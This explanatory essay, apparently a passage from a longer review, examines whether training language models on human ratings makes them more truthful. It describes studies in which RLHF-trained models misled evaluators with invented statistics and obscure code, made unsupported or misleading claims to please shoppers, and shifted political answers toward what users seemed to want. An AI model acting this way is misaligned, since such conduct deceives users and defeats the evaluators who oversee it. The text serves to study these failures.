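Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a firm that compares AI models, includes a measure of guessing:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The firm calls this the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon is 4%. A model that recalls few facts does not have to guess either, since the small model LFM3-1.7B had a rate of only 8%.

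The guessing rate doesn't measure calibration. Suppose a model is 60% confident on each of 100 questions, answers them all and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but all 40 of its failures are wrong answers, so its guessing rate is 100%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

The test's net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and counts refusals as zero. If it is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, it matches the 50% threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong and its guessing rate was about 57%. It guessed nearly as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra, but there were fewer questions it could not answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored only slightly above 0.

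A model's guessing rate can change considerably between versions while its accuracy barely moves. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports a guessing rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the next version's rate was 38 points lower, though Artificial Analysis measured the two versions' accuracy at 56% and 55%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%.

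Developers can evidently reduce guessing without teaching a model more facts. They face much the same public tests, so the tests alone cannot explain why guessing rates range from 4% to 59%. Developers must differ in how they train their models or in how much they penalise wrong answers, but the guessing rates are not enough to determine whether human ratings, automatic rewards or some other part of training causes the difference.

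## Does training on ratings make models more truthful, or only more convincing?

OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which learned from human ratings, generally gave true answers more often than the GPT-3 models they started from. In some later experiments with smaller models, accuracy fell after such training, or people approved more answers even though no more were correct. Much of the disagreement between these results depends on whether the source of the reward could distinguish true answers from false ones.

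### What TruthfulQA measures

Several of these studies use the same test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. A model trained to predict human writing may repeat the misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, possibly because they had learned to predict human writing better, including its superstitions.

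An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% by answering "No comment" to every question. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave true answers to 94% of the questions, and answers that were both true and informative to 87%. The best result for GPT-3 was 58% true, but only 21% both true and informative. The answer key is imperfect, since an independent checker disagreed with it on 7 of 100 questions.

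The test is useful for studying raters because pretraining pushes a model towards the wrong answers, and raters could correct this. But many people can recognise a well-known myth without looking anything up, so a high score is weaker evidence that the model is right about obscure dates and names, which raters would have to check.

### Gains in InstructGPT and GPT-4

Ouyang and colleagues ran TruthfulQA on the models from each stage of InstructGPT's training. The table shows results for the largest models (175 billion parameters), with a standard question-and-answer prompt and automatic grading.

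| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, the base model | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| After SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| After RLHF | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all of the increase came from uninformative ones. The large gain in answers that were both true and informative came with RLHF. Contractors had put helpfulness above truthfulness when they produced the training data, but on these questions a helpful answer probably had to be both true and informative, since neither a superstition nor "No comment" helps someone who asks about a broken mirror.

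The last row is the version OpenAI called InstructGPT. During RLHF, the team also kept training it to predict pretraining text, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at tasks such as translation. Adding this text lowered the share of true and informative answers at all three model sizes. In the smallest models, which had 1.3 billion parameters, the share fell from 52.4% to 28.5%. This fits the idea that models pick up misconceptions by imitating human writing. When people graded the answers, InstructGPT generally improved on GPT-3, except that the smallest model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

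The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. With an added instruction to answer "I have no comment" unless completely certain, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers to 31.5% of questions, only 7 points more than GPT-3. The questions put GPT-3 at some disadvantage, because Lin and colleagues had dropped many that it consistently answered correctly, but the improvement was only a couple of points smaller on questions they had not filtered this way.

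InstructGPT also invented fewer details in tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the text supplied. It added unsupported information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors judged the answers with the source text in front of them, which makes inventions easier to spot. But they came from the same team whose preferences had trained the model, so the rate would also have fallen if RLHF had taught InstructGPT to invent details that such people overlook. TruthfulQA has less of this problem because its grading relies on reference answers.

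One of InstructGPT's mistakes shows how an answer can become more polished without becoming true. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 produced a riddle about enlightenment and smelly feet. InstructGPT produced something in the form of a real explanation. It wrote that "some experts believe" a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state, listed other theories, and added that no hard evidence supports them.

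OpenAI reported a similar improvement for its next major model in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than the earlier GPT-3.5, but the version trained with RLHF did much better. It rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. But when asked for the surname of a rock singer named Elvis whose father was an actor, it still chose "Presley" instead of Perkins, the correct answer.

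OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, which had been public since 2021, so GPT-4 may have been trained on some of the answers. GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, but the two are different models, so the gap doesn't show what RLHF contributed. GPT-4's calibration got worse during post-training.

### Losses in smaller models

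Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found that models were less accurate on TruthfulQA after preference training. They trained four open models, with 1.4 to about 7 billion parameters, on roughly 100,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. Each model first learned to imitate the answers raters had chosen, then went through either RLHF or DPO. The test listed four or five possible answers to each question and told the model to repeat the correct one.

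The paper's text gives an average fall in truthfulness of 25%, while a chart caption says that truthfulness "slightly decreases". Both can be right if the 25% is a share of the starting accuracy, and another result in the paper suggests that it is. Li and colleagues report a 31% improvement in recognising immoral actions. The share of these actions that the models missed fell from 56.8% to about 39% after training, a drop of 17.5 percentage points, which is 31% of 56.8. By the same method, a model that began with 32% on TruthfulQA and fell by 25% would end at 24%.

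An 8-point drop would erase most of such a model's advantage over random guessing, which would score 20% to 25% with four or five options. The paper shows each model's accuracy only in the chart.

Most of the loss came from SFT, in which the models imitated answers that raters had chosen, so raters still had some influence on it. Learning which answers raters preferred over others did less harm. Another language model had written the chosen answers, which may have contained facts that the small models lacked. Training on such facts can make a model less accurate.

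The test also required the models to follow an instruction, which they did not always do. The smallest base model failed to repeat any of the options on about 8% of questions. In one example from Li and colleagues, a model gives the number of one option followed by the words of another. They report how often the base models followed the format, but not how often the trained ones did, so part of the loss could come from the trained models following the format less often.

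The newer *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) found that training on ordinary preferences can make a model more or less truthful, depending on the starting model. In one model, standard DPO lowered multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 50.0% to 47.2%, while a version that added labels for factual correctness raised it to 58.5%. In a model first fine-tuned on factually correct examples, standard DPO raised accuracy from 39.3% to 45.2%, and the version with labels raised it further.

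These losses do not cancel InstructGPT's gains. The largest InstructGPT had about 25 times as many parameters as the largest models Li and colleagues tested, and it learned from a small, screened team of contractors. Its main results also came from answers it wrote itself, which is the behaviour RLHF trains. Li and colleagues expected larger models to show the same losses but did not test them.

### Wrong answers that people approve

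TruthfulQA counts true answers but does not measure whether people can recognise the false ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge a model's work from before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers.

The first task was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

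In the second task, a model wrote Python programs to solve problems from a collection called APPS. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for QuALITY, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for APPS. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts.

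| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers in every case, although correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain the increase. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance.

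The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more plausible. On a question about open-access publishing, the original model gave a vague explanation of its wrong answer. The trained model supported the same answer with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which made them harder to read. Some incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

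Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Evaluators spent the full three minutes on QuALITY answers from both models and slightly longer on programs from the trained one. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result did not come from a few careless people. They also trained models with a reward for actual correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

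They also tested whether a probe could catch the misleading answers. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Their probe did little better than chance on programs from the RLHF model.

### The missing stories

Wen and colleagues presented their training process as ordinary. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They had planned to build on the study, but found faults in its code.

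During training on QuALITY, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified about 86% to 88% of the questions as impossible to answer from the shortened text. A model that guessed on these questions and answered all the others correctly would be right only about 57% of the time. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions.

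The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore judge whether the argument sounded right, but could not check it against the text. As a result, the model being trained usually could not find the correct answer, and would have received little reward for finding it.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes as the source of the reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model explain its reasoning before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had slipped from about 52% to about 50% in the original study. (A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%. Its low start may partly reflect unfinished answers, since guessing would give 50%.)

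To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new prompt but removed the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the stories therefore explains most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the original decline, as they suggest elsewhere in their article. The older model or the lack of written reasoning may have contributed.

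Wen and colleagues reply that the limits were realistic, because popular training software often cuts long inputs and many developers lack the computing power to avoid it. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long article, and that earlier research on debates between models had also hidden the story from the judges. Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in those debates had other ways to check an argument, and that the published paper mentions neither the missing stories nor the cuts. Wen and colleagues still regard the behaviour as unintended, though they accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

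The new results are also limited. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and recruited no evaluators, so nobody has measured whether the corrected model's wrong answers are more or less convincing. They did not rerun the programming experiment, which cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. These flaws may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they doubt that this explains most of the effect. They agree that training for human approval can reward misleading answers, but object that this experiment gives little evidence of how often that happens when developers train on paid raters' judgements.

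Still, evaluators in the original study approved many more wrong answers after the model's training than before, with the full passage in front of them. The experiment shows what can happen when a reward model cannot check an argument, but it does not show that RLHF usually has this effect.

### Ratings given before the facts come out

Raters often lack the evidence to check an answer. For example, a shopper may rate an assistant's advice before the product arrives. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with 1,200 imaginary shopping scenarios, in which a user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. Depending on the scenario, the researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information on the question.

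They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B stated that the product had the feature.

| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the information was missing, 62.3% of the original model's answers indicated this or otherwise expressed uncertainty, compared with 9.7% after RLHF. More than 80% of the trained model's answers received the highest possible satisfaction rating.

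To find out whether the model had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues asked it about the feature in a separate multiple-choice question and treated the probability of its answer as its belief. They then calculated

indifference to truth = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

They call this measure the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that disregards whether it is true. The index is 0 if a model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. The model's claims changed more than its beliefs did, which suggests that training mainly changed what the model reported. But the index compares two kinds of output, because the researchers inferred the beliefs from another kind of answer rather than from the model's internal states.

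The trained model also made more statements that were true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A fact-checker who looked only for false sentences would miss these. The misleading statements also became more harmful. In a statistical model of how good users' purchases were, the loss associated with a misleading truth grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss associated with an unsupported claim stayed about the same.

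The effects were much weaker outside the shopping task. On a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios, misleading truths, unsupported claims, vague wording and empty rhetoric each rose by about 8% to 10%. An AI judge counted them, and people who labelled the same kinds of language agreed with each other only slightly better than chance. The shopping results are more reliable because the researchers had set the facts themselves.

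### When approval follows correctness

The formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for agreement with users also applies to correctness. Accuracy rises if correct answers have a higher average exp(βr) than wrong ones. This requires the model to sometimes produce the correct answer and the reward to favour it. The original QuALITY training did not reliably meet either condition. In the shopping task, the reward favoured a pleasant claim whether or not it was true.

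A model can also become more truthful and more convincing at the same time. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones are persuasive. A persuasive style adds 1 to the reward. Correctness adds nothing in one version of the training and 0.5 in the other. People approve 65% of persuasive wrong answers and 40% of plain wrong ones. At β = 3, the results of this invented example are as follows.

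| | Before training | Correctness adds 0 | Correctness adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 50% | 82% |
| Persuasive answers among the wrong ones | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that people approve, as a share of all answers | 26% | 32% | 12% |

In both versions, people become more likely to approve a given wrong answer. But when correctness is also rewarded, the model gives so few wrong answers that people approve fewer than half as many of them as before. InstructGPT's gains are therefore compatible with the results of Wen and colleagues, since Ouyang and colleagues counted how many answers were true and didn't measure how often people believed the false ones.

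When the reward depends on checked answers, the main limit is the first condition, that the model can sometimes be right. *TruthRL* (2025) tested a reward that separates correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of uncertainty. Training with this reward gave the highest accuracy and the fewest false answers of the methods compared, which included RLHF. On questions that almost no method could answer, it mostly avoided false answers, while the other methods still produced many.

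Most human ratings fall between a first impression and a full check of the answer. Raters can reject a familiar myth from memory, and they can compare a short summary with its source. Training on such judgements should make a model more accurate, as it did for InstructGPT. But if raters have three minutes for an answer that would take an hour to check, they may rate a convincing argument as highly as a correct one. Training will then make the model's arguments more convincing whether or not its answers are right.

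## Whose judgement counts when raters disagree about what is true?

Two raters can choose different answers because one of them is mistaken, because they read the question differently, or because the matter is contested. A rater who thinks George W. Bush was in his first term in 2006 is mistaken, as anyone can confirm by checking the dates of his terms. If a user asks "Who was president in 2006?", one rater may think of the United States and another of Brazil, and both can be right. If the user asks whether Bush was a good president, the raters may agree on every date and still disagree about the answer. Some contested questions are partly factual, such as whether the invasion of Iraq made Americans safer.

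A developer would want to discard the mistake, have the model ask which country the user means, and have it describe the main views on Bush's record. But a preference pair records only which answer a rater chose, so all three disagreements look the same in the data.

### How a 55/45 split becomes one answer

If 55% of raters prefer answer A and 45% prefer answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, between the two answers' scores. Developers who collect several judgements of each pair often keep only the majority verdict, which widens the gap. With five raters drawn at random, the majority prefers A 59% of the time, and the gap becomes 0.38. The table shows how often a model would give A after training if it gave A and B equally often before.

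| Optimisation pressure | One rater per pair | Majority of five raters |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 55% | 59% |
| β = 3 | 65% | 76% |
| β = 10 | 88% | 98% |

Under strong pressure, the view of 45% of the raters almost disappears from the model's answers. The score also doesn't show whether the raters were unsure or held firm, opposed views. The gap is 0.20 if every rater picks A 55% of the time, and it is also 0.20 if 55% of raters always pick A and the other 45% always pick B.

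### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets that kept each rater's judgement. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The original public release of HelpSteer2 had excluded pairs with high disagreement, so they were missing from the training data of anyone who used it.

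The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and noted the likely causes. A pair could have more than one cause. The table lists the main causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
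| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

Most disagreements therefore had little to do with truth. Errors still played a part in up to a quarter of disagreements, because some raters missed an error or because raters disagreed about how much it mattered. The researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters, and they agreed only moderately with each other when they labelled the same pairs. Their list of causes also has no category for contested facts.

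Real reward models handle split votes worse than the calculation above implies. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref's majority verdicts, it gave its favoured answer an average 66% chance of winning even on pairs that most raters had called a tie, compared with 79% on pairs where raters agreed. They also tested whether a small gap between two answers' scores indicated that raters were divided. The AUC, here the chance that a divided pair has a smaller gap than an agreed one, was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every individual judgement did not help (0.44). A reward model probably learns general features of winning answers, so it can predict a clear winner even for a pair that divided its own raters.

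Zhang and colleagues proposed a reward model that outputs two numbers for each answer, an average score μ and a spread σ that is larger when raters are likely to disagree. It flags a pair as divided when

|μ(A) − μ(B)| − λ × (σ(A) + σ(B))

is low, with the weight λ tuned on separate examples. This raised the AUC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 without making the model any worse at predicting raters' choices. The improvement is real but modest, and the spread does not show whether raters disagree because some are mistaken or because the matter is contested.

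AI judges also tend to pick a winner when people are split. One judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed, about as often as when they agreed (73.1%). This problem can be worst for ambiguous questions. In a small sample from WildBench, answers that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous prompt lost five times out of six.

### Ratings that change from day to day

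Representing raters' disagreement makes sense only if each rater has a view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings are not settled preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later.

The researchers looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations with AI models, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and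 0 to another version of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several causes. Some raters had no preference, as with the greeting, some formed a judgement on the spot from whatever they noticed first, and some misread the task. The researchers add that raters may interpret a word such as "helpful" differently but each apply their own interpretation consistently, so repeating a question cannot reveal the difference.

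In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not have screened for it in advance.

This does not show that the consistent raters were right. A rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the 13-point difference. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way makes a better reward model.

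The 18.6% figure also concerns judgements of harm, which have no answer key, and doesn't show how many verdicts on facts would change. Repeating questions is still useful for factual claims. A rater who marks the same claim true on Monday and false on Friday must have been wrong once, so repetition can expose guessing, though not a firmly held misconception.

Suppose that of 100 raters, 40 know which term Bush was in, 30 share a misconception and 30 guess, half of them correctly. The correct answer gets 55% of the votes, and removing the guessers raises its share to 57%. But if 30 know the answer and 40 share the misconception, removing the guessers lowers its share from 45% to 43%. Consistency checks that remove guessers give more weight to the other raters' settled beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

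### Whose opinions end up in the model

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. Base models leaned somewhat to the right, and fine-tuned models leaned to the left. One OpenAI model trained with human feedback expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, a level of agreement far higher than in any large group of people. Strong optimisation would produce this near-unanimity from a much smaller majority among raters, though the result does not prove that it did.

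*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) applied a similar method to six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of 1,540 Pew questions, depending on the model, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 most partisan ones.

The lean depended heavily on who seemed to be asking. For 500 of the more partisan questions, the researchers added one sentence in which the user identified as a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the user identified as a progressive Democrat, the share rose to 85–93%. This shift may have been smaller partly because the models had less room to move in that direction. When asked what answer someone wanted to hear if they posed a survey question without stating their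 politics, the models chose the Democratic option 75% of the time.

A model's measured opinions therefore partly reflect sycophancy, and they also depend on the test used. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions lean considerably left, but that the popular Political Compass Test exaggerates this lean for some of them.

### Political lean in reward models trained on facts

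If raters' politics caused the lean, training on facts instead of preferences should remove it. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics, then scored them with reward models. Three public models trained on human preferences all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

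The researchers then trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sources of facts, including science questions and claims checked against Wikipedia, and base models of three sizes. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the new reward models also favoured left-leaning statements, and larger models usually did so more strongly.

Fulay and colleagues checked two possible explanations for the lean. The first was political material in the data, which made up about 2% of one source and less than 1% of the others. The lean remained after they removed it. The second was wording, since false statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more negations, for instance. A simple model that counted only short sequences of words reproduced the lean for just one of the four sources.

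The lean may instead come from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) attributes value biases in reward models to pretraining. The lean may also arise because some partisan statements rest on factual claims, and on certain topics the evidence supports one side's claims more often. This could explain why left-leaning statements scored higher on climate change, but it is less convincing as an explanation for their higher scores on labour unions. On taxes, right-leaning statements scored higher. Whether a government should raise taxes is not a question of fact, so a reward model trained only on facts has no sound basis for preferring either answer.

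The result is limited because an AI model wrote the political statements and may have made one side's more appealing. Also, the largest model the researchers trained had only 6.9 billion parameters and may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven reward models with Pew survey answers and reached a different conclusion. The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and matched people with strong political views on either side relatively poorly. Both studies included the reward model UltraRM, so the choice of models can't fully explain the different results. Fulay and colleagues measured which of two statements scored higher, whereas Yang compared how a model's scores were spread across several options with how a group's answers were spread. A reward model that leans only slightly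 left could favour the left in the first test and still resemble a group with mixed opinions in the second.

### Developers' rules on contested topics

Developers can also decide how models should handle a dispute and instruct raters to reward answers that comply. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should take an objective point of view by default and, where a topic has several significant perspectives, describe them fairly, especially those with reliable evidence. A rater who follows this rule marks down an answer that argues only for the rater's own side.

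A rule in the rater's guide can make raters agree without changing their minds. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 1% of the time. If 55% of raters prefer that answer, training at β = 2 raises its frequency to about 1.5%. If the guide requires the answer and 99% of raters comply, the same training raises it to 99%. The preference data then looks like near-unanimous human judgement, although the judgement came from whoever wrote the guide.

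### The US order on "truth-seeking" models

Governments have begun to set rules of this kind. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order covering language models bought by federal agencies. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

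The first principle resembles what Ouyang and colleagues asked of InstructGPT's raters. The second is harder to apply, because the order contains positions on contested matters. It classes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideology, along with the suppression of facts about race or sex. If a user asks whether unconscious bias affects hiring and the model summarizes the research, an agency could judge the answer truthful or ideological.

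The White House budget office's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) told agencies how to carry out the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Agencies must ask sellers for basic documents, such as a summary of a model's training and known risks. They may also ask what the developer did in post-training that affects factual accuracy, and whether it changed the model to comply with another government's rules. Neither the order nor the guidance mentions raters. Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate their own models.

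By late 2026, some agencies were applying the order more strictly than others. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency dropped an earlier ban on partisan judgements after companies objected. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that puts accuracy first, but the government may test it for truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a day later the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates that keep both principles and told them that compliance is mandatory.

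### Chinese rules and DeepSeek-R1

AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) compared the US order to China's state-driven approach. The Chinese rules are broader, since the US order sets conditions for selling to the government, while China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. The measures require these services to uphold "core socialist values" and to improve the accuracy of their output. Developers must also write clear labelling rules that comply with the measures, train the raters who apply them, and check samples of the raters' work. If the official account of an event is false or incomplete, a developer may be unable to meet both the political and accuracy requirements.

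Such restrictions can be in a model's weights as well as in filters outside it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. In DeepSeek's own app, the model sometimes began to answer a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings before the app replaced the text with a refusal, which an outside filter can do. But DeepSeek also published the weights, and people who ran the model on their own computers still got refusals or the Chinese government's position on such topics, so part of the restriction was in the weights. To find out what fine-tuning has put there, Lin suggests changing the fine-tuning while leaving any outside filters as they are.

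The US company Perplexity did something close to this in February 2025. It trained the published DeepSeek-R1 model further on questions the model tended to avoid, and released the result as R1 1776, which answered them. The original model had probably kept much of the relevant information, as when post-training changes only how stored information is turned into answers. But the new training data also contained answers, so some of the facts may have come from Perplexity.

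DeepSeek has not published the data behind the restrictions. The restrictions could come from raters' choices, from written example answers, or from text the company left out of pretraining. The case shows that post-trained weights can contain a political restriction, but not that raters put it there.

### One standard or several?

The case for a single standard of accuracy is strongest where evidence can settle the question. If 45% of raters wrongly think Bush was in his first term in 2006, a model that gives their answer 45% of the time reflects their views but misinforms users. Describing the split as a difference of opinion would also be misleading. A single standard also lets developers check raters against an answer key, which they cannot do if every view counts as valid.

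The case for representing disagreement is strongest where there is no answer key, or where whoever writes the key has a stake in the answer. A model that gives only the majority view on a contested question suggests more agreement than there is, and a 55/45 majority could reverse with a different group of raters. A single standard also gives great power to the company or government that sets it, and near-unanimous ratings can make it hard to see how that power was used.

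The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because a description of a disagreement can be accurate or inaccurate. For example, it is true that historians disagree about Bush's presidency, but false that they disagree about when his second term began. Raters could judge both statements by the same standard if someone had first worked out whether the question was factual, ambiguous or contested. A developer that collects only one judgement per pair of responses, as OpenAI did for most of InstructGPT's comparisons, cannot tell which questions its raters disagree on.

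## What makes human feedback follow the truth more closely?

Raters often miss false statements because they don't have enough time to check them. Some remedies don't change the raters' task. For example, developers can match example answers to facts the model can already recall, penalise agreement with false beliefs, or correct a reward model's bias towards high stated confidence. Other remedies change the task by giving raters evidence or an AI assistant, asking narrower questions, or using software to do the checking.

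### Answers that come with evidence

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser, which it used to search, follow links and copy passages before writing an answer that cited them. Raters saw these passages when they compared pairs of answers. They could judge whether the passages supported a claim and whether the sources looked trustworthy, without having to research the claim themselves. The OpenAI team argued that this task is easier to do and easier to write clear instructions for, so raters should agree more often.

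The best version of the browsing model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, better than GPT-3 without the browser. The team did not directly measure how often the model invented details, because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot. The model also sometimes relied on poor sources. When asked whether dreaming and wishing bring success, it answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

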